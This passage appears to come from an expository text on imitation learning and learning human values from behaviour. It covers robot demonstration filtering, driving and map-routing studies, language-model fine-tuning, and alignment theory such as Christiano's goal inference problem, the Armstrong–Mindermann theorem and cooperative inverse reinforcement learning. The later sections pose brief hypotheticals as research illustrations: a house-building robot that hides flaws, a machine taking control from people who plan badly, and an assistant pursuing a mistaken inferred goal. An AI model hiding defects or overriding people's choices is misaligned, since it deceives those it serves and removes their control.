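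In the Square task, the robot has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The researchers trained one clone that saw only the current situation and another that also had a memory of earlier ones. The table shows how often each clone succeeded.

| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Clone without memory | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experienced | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two inexperienced | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
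| Experienced and inexperienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All six | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| One other experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Adding the inexperienced operators' demonstrations to the experienced operators' made the clone without memory worse but improved the clone with memory. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that memory helps because people act on more than what they currently see. For example, an operator who has just missed a grasp may try a different angle even though the nut hasn't moved. A clone without memory is trained on two different actions for the same state and can only treat the difference as noise. Some of the damage that seems to come from poor demonstrators may therefore come from leaving the past out of the state.

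Skill still mattered, since 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator gave better clones than 300 from the mixed group.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

An engineer who suspects that some demonstrations do harm can try to remove them. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) does this with a score based on the frequencies in the robot arm's movement, and discards the demonstrations with the highest scores. But Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, showed that the score simplifies to

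$$W = T\sum_t \lVert x_t \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the position of the robot's hand at time $t$ and $T$ is the number of recorded positions. Shuffling the positions leaves $W$ unchanged, so the score can't distinguish a smooth movement from a jerky one. It mostly measures how long the demonstration took. On Square, ranking by the score and ranking by length give almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.999.

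Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, judge demonstrations by their effect on the trained program:

1. Train a clone on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task many times, and count each success as 1 and each failure as −1.
2. For every action in those attempts, estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the clone's choosing it.
3. Add up each demonstration's contributions, with a plus sign for successful attempts and a minus sign for failed ones.
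4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

In one of their tests, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin into place. People slid the bin in two-thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it in the rest. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The clone always slid the bin and failed every time. When trained on filtered demonstrations, it lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. A different filter, which favoured consistent movements, did not help because it rated the lifting demonstrations as worse. The people who slid the bin had made no mistake, since sliding worked before the weight was changed. A demonstration that was optimal when it was recorded can therefore be harmful to learn from if conditions later change.

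Xu and colleagues compared filters on the robomimic recordings, where the operators differed naturally in skill. They trained a diffusion policy, a newer kind of clone that generates movements by gradually removing noise from a random start. When trained on all 300 demonstrations of Square, the policy succeeded 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the shortest half and 70.7% for a random half. Choosing short demonstrations was therefore better than choosing at random but did not make up for the lost data. With the best filter, which kept three-quarters of the demonstrations, the policy succeeded 82.4% of the time. The 95% interval for that filter's advantage over the full data runs from −0.9 to 6.4 percentage points, and no filter was significantly better than using everything after Xu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

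Some filters seriously hurt performance. One that selected for variety kept 75 demonstrations, 51 from the inexperienced operators and two from the experienced ones. The clone trained on them succeeded 41.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one trained on 75 demonstrations chosen at random. Agia and colleagues had also found that removing almost any demonstration of Square made the clone worse, although filtering helped on a harder two-arm task.

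The way researchers measure success can also create an apparent gain. Xu and colleagues first tested each clone at many points in its training, with 50 attempts each time, and reported the best result. By that measure, keeping the shortest three-quarters of the demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final version, with 200 attempts, the same filtering lowered success from 80.5% to 79.5%. Luck is a likely cause of the difference, but not a certain one, because they also changed the random seed for the tests. With 50 attempts, the standard error for a clone that succeeds 80% of the time is 5.7 percentage points, and picking the best of many such results favours the lucky ones. Mandlekar and colleagues also reported the best result from each training run, so the success rates in the table are probably too high.

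Filtering demonstrations produces the clearest gains when some of them are failures. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) significantly improved its policies by filtering out low-quality demonstrations such as failed attempts. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) included tests in which operators deliberately made mistakes in half the demonstrations. Success on such data is weak evidence that a filter will help when every operator was trying to do the task well and every attempt succeeded.

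### Marking good and bad actions

A filter discards whole demonstrations, including the good parts of bad ones. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead kept all the data and marked which actions were good. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. The robot learns from human demonstrations and then attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
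2. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The program labels an action "positive" if the robot then makes more progress than predicted by at least some threshold, and "negative" otherwise.
4. The policy learns to predict the actions in all the data, given their labels. When the robot is working, the program always asks it for a "positive" action.

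Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 600 steps. If it predicts 520 after 50 more steps, the robot is 30 steps ahead of schedule. If it predicts 570, the robot is 20 steps behind.

During the first stage of training, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, the threshold was set so that only about 30% of the human data counted as positive. The method therefore doesn't treat people as optimal at this stage. When the company adapts the model to a particular task, however, it first trains on demonstrations that are all labelled positive, which Amin and colleagues found gave slightly better results.

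They also label every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. They call this reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". But they warn that interrupting a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method for humanoid robots in shops, labels corrections the same way.

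Assuming that a correction is better than what the robot would otherwise have done is weaker than assuming that the operator is optimal. The weaker assumption is often reasonable when the robot is about to drop a cup. But if the operator rescues the cup slowly, the policy learns the slow rescue as good behaviour.

In making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the final model also learned from the robot's own attempts and from the corrections. A better test of the reward used no corrections and had the robot fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot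 succeeded 97% of the time.

### Driving where accidents are rare

Clones also make mistakes that their demonstrators never made. A small steering error can put a car in a position no careful driver would have been in, where the clone has no examples to follow and is more likely to err again. Suppose a clone has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each of 100 steps. On average, it spends 0.1 steps off course if it recovers at once, but about five if it never recovers. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that losses from cloning can grow with the square of the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is perfect.

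Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested whether adding a reward to imitation learning would help. They used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. Their reward only penalised coming too close to another object or to the edge of the road. Everything else about good driving had to come from the imitation objective.

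The researchers tested the programs on ten-second scenes in simulation and counted a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. They also identified the hardest 1% of scenes, using a model that predicted where an existing planner would crash or nearly crash. "Closed-loop imitation" in the table means imitation in which the program trains in the simulator, where its own errors affect what happens next.

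| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The 38% reduction in failures that the paper highlights applies to the hardest scenes, where the failure rate fell from 4.21% to 2.59%. Across all scenes, imitation with the added reward failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation. The car also covered less distance, so more cautious driving may explain some of the improvement in the hardest scenes. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress made the car go further without much loss of safety.

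The simulator may also have made the combined method look worse than it was. The other cars repeated their recorded movements and couldn't brake for a car that drove differently from the original. Collisions of this kind made up 15 of 40 sampled failures for the combined method, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation.

The reward probably helped most in the hardest scenes because recordings of good drivers contain so few dangerous situations. Passing a parked car with ten centimetres to spare is almost the same movement as scraping it, so an imitation objective barely distinguishes the two. A collision penalty does distinguish them, even if no demonstration includes a crash.

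### Predicting the routes people take

Google Maps used demonstrations to learn which routes people prefer. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how a program used 110 million trips to infer a reward for every stretch of road in its network. Learning a reward instead of a policy lets the program store one number for each stretch of road and use those numbers to plan a route to any destination.

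The paper reports a 16–24% improvement in route quality over a planner that used predicted travel times and hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Quality here means the share of test trips for which the program's route exactly matched the traveller's. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in a smaller set of cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

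This test treats the traveller's route as correct by definition, so a better route would count as a mistake. The result shows that the learned reward predicts people's choices, but not that anyone arrived sooner or enjoyed the trip more. The trips also came from people who had the app's navigation switched on. Many of them were presumably following its directions, so the program may partly have learned to reproduce routes that its earlier versions recommended.

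Allowing for noise in people's choices improved the predictions. In the nine test cities, three methods based on noisy rationality matched 49.9–50.3% of car trips when they used the most detailed model of the reward. A margin-based method, which assumes that the traveller took the best route, matched 46.8% with the same model.

An example from Nottingham shows both the value and the risk of trusting travellers' choices. The map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. People drove through anyway, so the program gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This produced the right route, but the gate wasn't the reason people chose it. If someone later corrected the map, the leftover reward could send too much traffic down that road until the program was retrained. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* acknowledges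 that some learned rewards will not reflect what users want, even after efforts to remove poor routes from the data.

### Questions with many right answers

Companies usually train a language model on human answers by supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning. The state is the question and the answer so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word).

Joshi and colleagues proved that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations can fail even when the expert is never wrong. In a version of their example, a question has 101 correct answers and the expert always gives the same one. The learner considers two rules for which answers are correct. The true rule accepts all 101, while the false rule accepts 100 answers, the expert's and 99 wrong ones. For each rule, the learner has a policy that picks at random among the answers the rule accepts. The expert's answer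 has a probability of 1/100 under the false rule and 1/101 under the true one, so maximising the likelihood selects the false rule. The learner is then right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

A more flexible model could simply memorise the expert's answer to this question, but that wouldn't tell it what to do with a new one. Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that works with the rules directly:

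1. Give every possible rule a weight of 1.
2. Answer each question with the answer that has the most weight behind it, adding up the weights of all the rules that accept it.
3. Look at the expert's answer and discard every rule that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The learner can make only a limited number of mistakes, even without feedback on whether its own answers were right. Because the learner chose the answer with the most weight, the doubling in step 4 adds no more weight than step 3 removes, so the total never exceeds the number of rules at the start. The true rule always survives, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total, so with 1,000 rules the learner makes at most nine mistakes. A simple majority vote among the surviving rules could make hundreds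 of mistakes.

Step 3 relies on the expert always being correct, since one wrong demonstration could eliminate the true rule. For imperfect experts, Joshi and colleagues reduce a rule's weight instead of discarding it. The method is mainly of theoretical interest for large models. If each possible setting of a network's billion 32-bit parameters is a rule, the limit is 32 billion mistakes, and no computer could keep track of the weights.

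### Reading a language model's scores as values

A language model gives each possible next token a score, $\ell(s,a)$, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. This is the formula for noisy rationality with $\sigma = 1$, so one can read the scores as soft Q-values and work backwards to a reward. The next state is just the text with the new token added. With no discounting, the soft Bellman equation gives

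$$r(s,a) = \ell(s,a) - \log\sum_b e^{\ell(s',b)}$$

where the last term is zero once the answer is complete. When we add these rewards over a whole answer, most of the terms cancel:

$$\text{total reward} = \log \pi(\text{answer}\,|\,\text{question}) + \log\sum_b e^{\ell(s_0,b)}$$

The second term depends only on the question (state $s_0$), so this reward ranks answers by how likely the model is to write them. If 70% of the people in the training data repeat a popular misconception and 30% give the correct answer, a perfect clone gives the misconception a reward 0.85 higher than the correct answer. The calculation assumes that the answer people write most often is the best one.

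Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, a 2017 method that uses the same formula but learns its Q-values from a real reward. A clone's scores have the same form but are learned without a reward. They are a version of the log-probability reward from econometrics, which fits any behaviour, good or bad.

### How a clone can beat its demonstrators

A model that maximises this reward always gives its most likely answer, while a model trained by ordinary behavioural cloning chooses answers in proportion to how often people gave them. Always choosing the most likely answer can make a model better than every person it learned from.

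Suppose 25 people face the same choice between two actions, and each has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. A clone that copies how often they choose each action will also be right about 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the most common choice among the 25 is right about 85% of the time. With many more people, it is almost always right. People can also have different blind spots. If three doctors each reliably recognise two of three diseases, and each misses a different one, the majority is right about all three.

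Something similar happens with continuous actions, because a clone trained on squared error learns the average action. Suppose the steering errors of 25 drivers are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The error in their average then has a standard deviation of 1 degree. But if all the drivers also steer 2 degrees too far to the left, the average will be 2 degrees too far to the left as well, however many drivers there are.

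Real experts often make the same errors. A program that copied the most common choice of the football coaches Romer studied would keep kicking on fourth downs when it should try for a first down. Similarly, if most doctors gave chest pain too much weight, averaging their judgments would preserve that error.

Averaging good actions can produce a bad one. If half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it. A clone that follows one of the recorded paths avoids the tree.

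### When a reward adds most

A reward can't add much when competent people have already demonstrated what to do in the situations a program will face. In a simple robomimic task, moving a drink can from one bin to another, Xu and colleagues' diffusion policy succeeded 96.7% of the time with no reward and no filtering. Cloning is also a natural choice for predicting what people will do, as long as circumstances stay the same.

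Even a reliable policy trained by imitation can be slow, because it learns the demonstrators' pace. When Physical Intelligence's robot learned to fold T-shirts and shorts, imitation already brought its success rate close to the maximum. Two rounds of practice with a reward, without any human corrections, then raised the number of items it folded per hour by about 50%. The reward penalised every step, so the robot scored higher by finishing sooner than the people who had taught it.

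A reward is most useful when demonstrators share a mistake, when dangerous situations are rare in the demonstrations, or when conditions have changed since the demonstrations were recorded. A reward also requires a way to recognise success. It is easy to tell whether a shirt is folded or a car has crashed, but much harder to score an essay or a piece of advice.

The learner must also be able to use the reward, which is difficult with a fixed set of human demonstrations. Mandlekar and colleagues tested a method by Fujimoto and colleagues that restricts the maximum in its value update to actions like those in the data. When trained on records of partly trained programs lifting a cube, the method succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the clone without memory. When trained on six people's demonstrations of the Square task, it succeeded 14.0% of the time, compared with 52.7% for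 the clone.

One test by Mandlekar and colleagues should have made the reward especially useful, because it paired a successful human attempt with a failed one from every starting position. The clone imitated both kinds of attempt alike and succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the method that used the reward. The researchers found these 2021 results surprising. The later robots and the simulated cars had the advantage of trying their own actions and learning from what happened, which this learner could not do.

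## Learning human values from behaviour

Nobody can write down a score for a good life or a well-run city, and some researchers hope that a machine could learn one by watching people. The assumption that people behave optimally matters most here. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that infers someone's goals from what they type on a laptop. If the person often forgets and resets their passwords, the program may conclude that they want to reset passwords. A program trained only to imitate the person would reset a password now and then, but an assistant that maximised the inferred reward would look for ways to reset more of them.

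When a machine infers a reward from human demonstrations, a human mistake that gets into the reward becomes a goal, and a more capable machine will pursue it further. Copying the behaviour directly keeps the mistake about as large as it was in the demonstrations.

### What unlimited data would leave open

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes what he calls the easy goal inference problem, in which a machine must find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants. The machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. The problem is "easy" only because it leaves out practical obstacles such as missing data, and Christiano considers it wide open.

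Machine learning normally improves by predicting better, but the table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. A machine that follows it will repeat the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, the machine has to discard some of their behaviour, and it needs a model of their mistakes to know which parts. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair".

He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard as describing all of human behaviour. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would probably be something like reproductive success, which people don't want an assistant to maximise for them.

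### One behaviour, many rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this worry as a theorem. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy.

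Suppose someone in the two-step problem always waits and then takes. The original reward $R$ gives 1 for stopping, 3 for taking and 0 for waiting or skipping. Each row of the table explains this behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest total reward | $R$ | Wait, then take |
| Chooses the lowest total reward | $-R$ | Wait, then skip |
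| Waits and then takes, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others | Copy the person |

The second row describes an anti-rational person, who hates getting the 3 and always plans in the worst possible way. No observation of this person's choices counts against that description, even though it sounds absurd.

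For the general proof, let $\pi$ be any policy that doesn't randomise, and let $p(R)$ be the policy that planner $p$ produces from reward $R$.

1. For any reward at all, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward.
2. Suppose that $p(R) = \pi$. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so every explanation has a mirror image with the opposite reward.

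Because every reward remains possible, a machine can't guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity from reward shaping, which observers can reduce by watching the person in a second environment. That wouldn't help here, because the person's policy $\pi$ already includes what they would do in every environment.

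When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. The pairs in the last two rows of the table need only a description of the behaviour and a few more lines of code, so they are close to the minimum length. The mirror image of any pair is longer by only two minus signs. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, since it only has to run the behaviour.

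They have not proved that the intended explanation is more complex than these strange ones, but they argue informally that it is, because human judgements about bias contain a great deal of detail. If brains contain something like a planner and a reward, the intended pair might also be the shortest description of the behaviour. A strict preference for simplicity would then reject the strange pairs because they would be slightly longer.

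I wouldn't rely on that margin to rule out the mirror image. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the minus signs added ten bits, the original would be about a thousand times as probable. But a program that searches for the lowest total can be just as short as one that searches for the highest. Whether the mirror image needs ten extra bits or none depends on the programming language, which has nothing to do with the person.

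The actions of a machine that serves people depend on how it divides their behaviour into a planner and a reward, because it acts on the reward and tries to do better than the planner. Someone who only wants to predict what happens can use any division that fits. For this reason, the argument doesn't imply that simplicity is useless in physics, as a critic could also object. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and silly divisions fit that history too, such as an empty beginning with a law that lists everything that happens next.

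### The assumptions people use on each other

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as reasonable, and that it can't learn these normative assumptions from behaviour alone. People must already have some, because they constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree.

One such assumption concerns what a person could plausibly care about. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Almost everyone would call this a mistake. Customers might also pay less when the shop assistant is rude. Rudeness is also unrelated to the product, but most of us think it's reasonable to care about it. Sen's example of the last apple required the same kind of judgement.

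Another assumption is that people usually know what they want and say so. If someone eats a donut and later says they wish they had gone to the vegetarian café, we take this as evidence that the donut was a lapse. Christiano's table already includes everything the person would say, including their regrets and their conclusions after long reflection, so speech adds no observations in his problem. It helps only if the machine also assumes that such statements tend to be true.

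That assumption rules out the possibility that a person says the opposite of what they want, and it is much easier to defend than the assumption that every action is optimal. But people praise presents they dislike and defend habits they would rather not have. A machine could ask people which of their statements to trust, but their answers could be unreliable in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people described their own values. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

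Choosing what to ask people about their values also requires a theory. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons and a machine can ask about only a few. To find out whether someone values integrity, it might ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, but to think of that question it would already need some idea of what integrity is.

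Lists of known biases are more concrete, but they don't measure how strongly a bias affects a particular person. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why irrelevant numbers seem to have a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine, and how anyone could measure that effect in one person.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision might help. In another of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he will probably win. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could read her thoughts could tell them apart, provided they knew which part of her calculation represented winning. Identifying that part in a brain is itself a hard problem.

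These sources of evidence make the problem more manageable. A machine that assumes people are usually sincere, and that random digits don't matter to them, can correct many ordinary errors. It will still have trouble where people disagree about what counts as an error, as they do in many of the most important decisions.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports more optimistic findings. A Bayesian model, it says, can recover the values behind people's choices in detail, with well-calibrated uncertainty, and it suggests extending the approach to richer models of reasoning. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model starts with assumptions about how values lead to choices. The paper studied how people treat each other in economic games, where the experimenter knows the payoffs and those assumptions are easier to defend than elsewhere.

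### Why a good teacher doesn't act optimally

A person who knows that a machine is learning from them has a reason to act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot, in which both receive the person's reward but only the person knows what it is. The game also avoids a simpler flaw in copying a person's reward, which is that a robot that sees someone wanting coffee would want coffee itself, when it should fetch coffee for them.

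In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Working alone, the person should make two staples, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, which is worth 1. But a robot that assumes the person is acting optimally would see two staples, estimate $\theta$ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 at the start, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

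In general, two staples lead to a total of $92(1-\theta)$ and one of each leads to 51. One of each is therefore better than two staples when $\theta$ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips when $\theta$ is below 51/92. Someone working alone would choose one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. So behaving optimally may not be the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects it.

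Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulated navigation, with 500 random rewards in each condition. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teacher visited other good areas too, and robots did better after these demonstrations on all three measures. The robot learned most when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations. When it assumed perfect behaviour, many different rewards led to the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was correct.

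A person can even teach a robot by doing nothing. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) simulated a person and a robot cooking together. Both sandwiches and tomato soup need bread and meat. In the best joint strategy, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes and one who wants a sandwich waits. Waiting would be wasteful for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the person doesn't want soup. With four recipes, the pair made the right meal over 90% of the time when the person taught this way, even if the person's choices were noisy. Without teaching, they succeeded about 70% of the time with a rational person and 40% with a noisy one. A small pilot study gave some encouraging signs that real people teach robots like this, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

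### When the person doesn't follow the expected strategy

A robot that never expects to be taught can be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape from four blocks. After two blocks, the person can place the third at the side or on top. A squat shape needs it at the side, while a tall shape allows either. Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the squat shape. If the robot thinks the person is acting as they would alone, then after seeing the block at the side it raises that probability to

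$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b = 0.3$, the result is only 0.46, so the robot finishes the tall shape. It does the same if the person puts the block on top. Someone who wants the squat shape can do nothing to get it, however rational the robot assumes they are.

A robot that assumes the person is teaching it infers that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion. It therefore treats a block placed at the side as clear evidence that the person wants the squat shape.

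Expecting teaching helps only if the person is teaching. Suppose 30% of people want the squat shape. The robot that doesn't expect teaching always builds the tall one, so it is wrong 30% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is never wrong with people who teach. But if people act as they would alone, half of those who want the tall shape put the block at the side, and that robot is wrong 35% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers worry about this sensitivity, but reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what people do. That seems right for people who use the robot often, since they can learn how to get either shape, but it helps little when someone uses it for the first time.

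More serious failures occur when people can't carry out the strategy the robot expects. Suppose someone wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. If the robot assumes they could solve it unaided, it will conclude when they give up that they don't care about solving it, and it won't give them the hint. Or suppose a robot builds houses and hides the flaws. Buyers approve the houses because they never see the flaws, but the robot assumes that a buyer who minded would have rejected the house, so it takes each approval as evidence that the buyer doesn't mind hidden flaws.

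The robot's choice of which options to offer can also hide its mistake. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a robot that only offers B and C will see them choose B every time. It will become more confident in a ranking that the other two comparisons would have contradicted.

Malik and colleagues' method relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality by allowing any rule that bases the person's choices on their Q-values, so it can handle noise. But it still assumes that the person has full information, which the buyer lacks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for learning near-optimal policies for both the human and the assistant over repeated rounds, but real people may not follow the human's policy.

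*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more fundamentally that the robot is uncertain about which utility function the person has but assumes they have one. If some values can't be traded off against each other on a single scale, no amount of teaching will reveal a true trade-off between them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that people construct some of their preferences as they go, so there may be nothing fixed to infer. These problems matter little for preferences about tomato soup, but they could matter for a choice between a career and a family.

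Even a robot with the right reward might pursue it in ways people would hate. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if someone plans badly, a robot could often get them more of their own reward by taking control from them. They define overriding a person's preferences as putting them in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by their own reward. On this definition, an advertisement that tricks someone into buying a useless product overrides their preferences. But a machine that treats every purchase as rational would infer that the advertisement had worked and the customer was happy.

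### Hidden information and long plans

Steinhardt and Evans show how procrastination can mislead a model that assumes people are noisily rational. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper. The work is unpleasant, and she waits until the last day. A perfectly rational person would start at once or never, because waiting slightly reduces the reward and has no benefit. By the sixth day, the model assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the model attributes the whole delay to noise, and its estimate of the paper's value to her returns to roughly where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the paper being worth less than the effort.

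Long plans make values hard to infer even when the person has no bias. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts 99% of their days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small errors about how they pursue it may score lower, so choosing the better predictor would select the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, but someone has to decide which predictions those are.

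The most plentiful behavioural data are poorly suited to learning human values. Many online services record short visits by many people, which can't show how one person carries out a plan over time. Even a long record of one person's browsing may show months of reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed.

It isn't always clear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans describe a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Using software that labels the blow as a choice means assuming that the reflex reveals what the pilot values.

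### Values inferred from other values

People care about many things that they never get a chance to act on. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. He has never had to run away from one, but anyone can guess his view, because scorpions threaten his health and people generally value their health. He argues that machines could likewise infer much of what behaviour doesn't show by working out which values serve other values.

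On his account, an outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things they value. Suppose someone believes that a vaccine would cut their risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and that having flu is 100 units worse than not having it. If they don't care about vaccination for its own sake, it is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 units to them. An observer can also infer from someone's decision to get vaccinated that they probably want to avoid flu and would probably welcome other ways of avoiding it. A program that only gave vaccination a positive reward would not make this inference.

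This improves on treating each preference as a separate fact, particularly for new technologies and disasters that nobody has experienced. But it needs some basic values to start from. If an observer gets the sign of every basic value wrong, the formula reverses the sign of every value derived from them, so the method can't rule out a complete reversal. The method also depends on the person's beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless, and leaves the answer open. The machine could help them get what they want now or what they would want if they knew the facts, and choosing between these takes another normative assumption.

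### The case for imitation

Imitation avoids most of these difficulties. A machine that predicts what a person would do and then does it does not have to distinguish the person's mistakes from their preferences. More data makes its predictions more accurate, and people can check them against what the person does. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour and machines that match experts, even if no one solved the goal inference problem.

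However, imitation needs demonstrations that fit the machine's situation. Steinhardt and Evans note that a software agent would never do most of what people do in books and videos. They also doubt that the habits of 1930s drivers would transfer easily to a self-driving car, even though the task is the same. A learned reward can transfer more easily than copied behaviour.

The main drawback of imitation is that it reproduces human limits, including any errors that people share. A clone of Alice would put off her paper for eight days and write it on the ninth. That is a poor way to write a paper, but an assistant that assumed she planned rationally would have abandoned the paper by day six.
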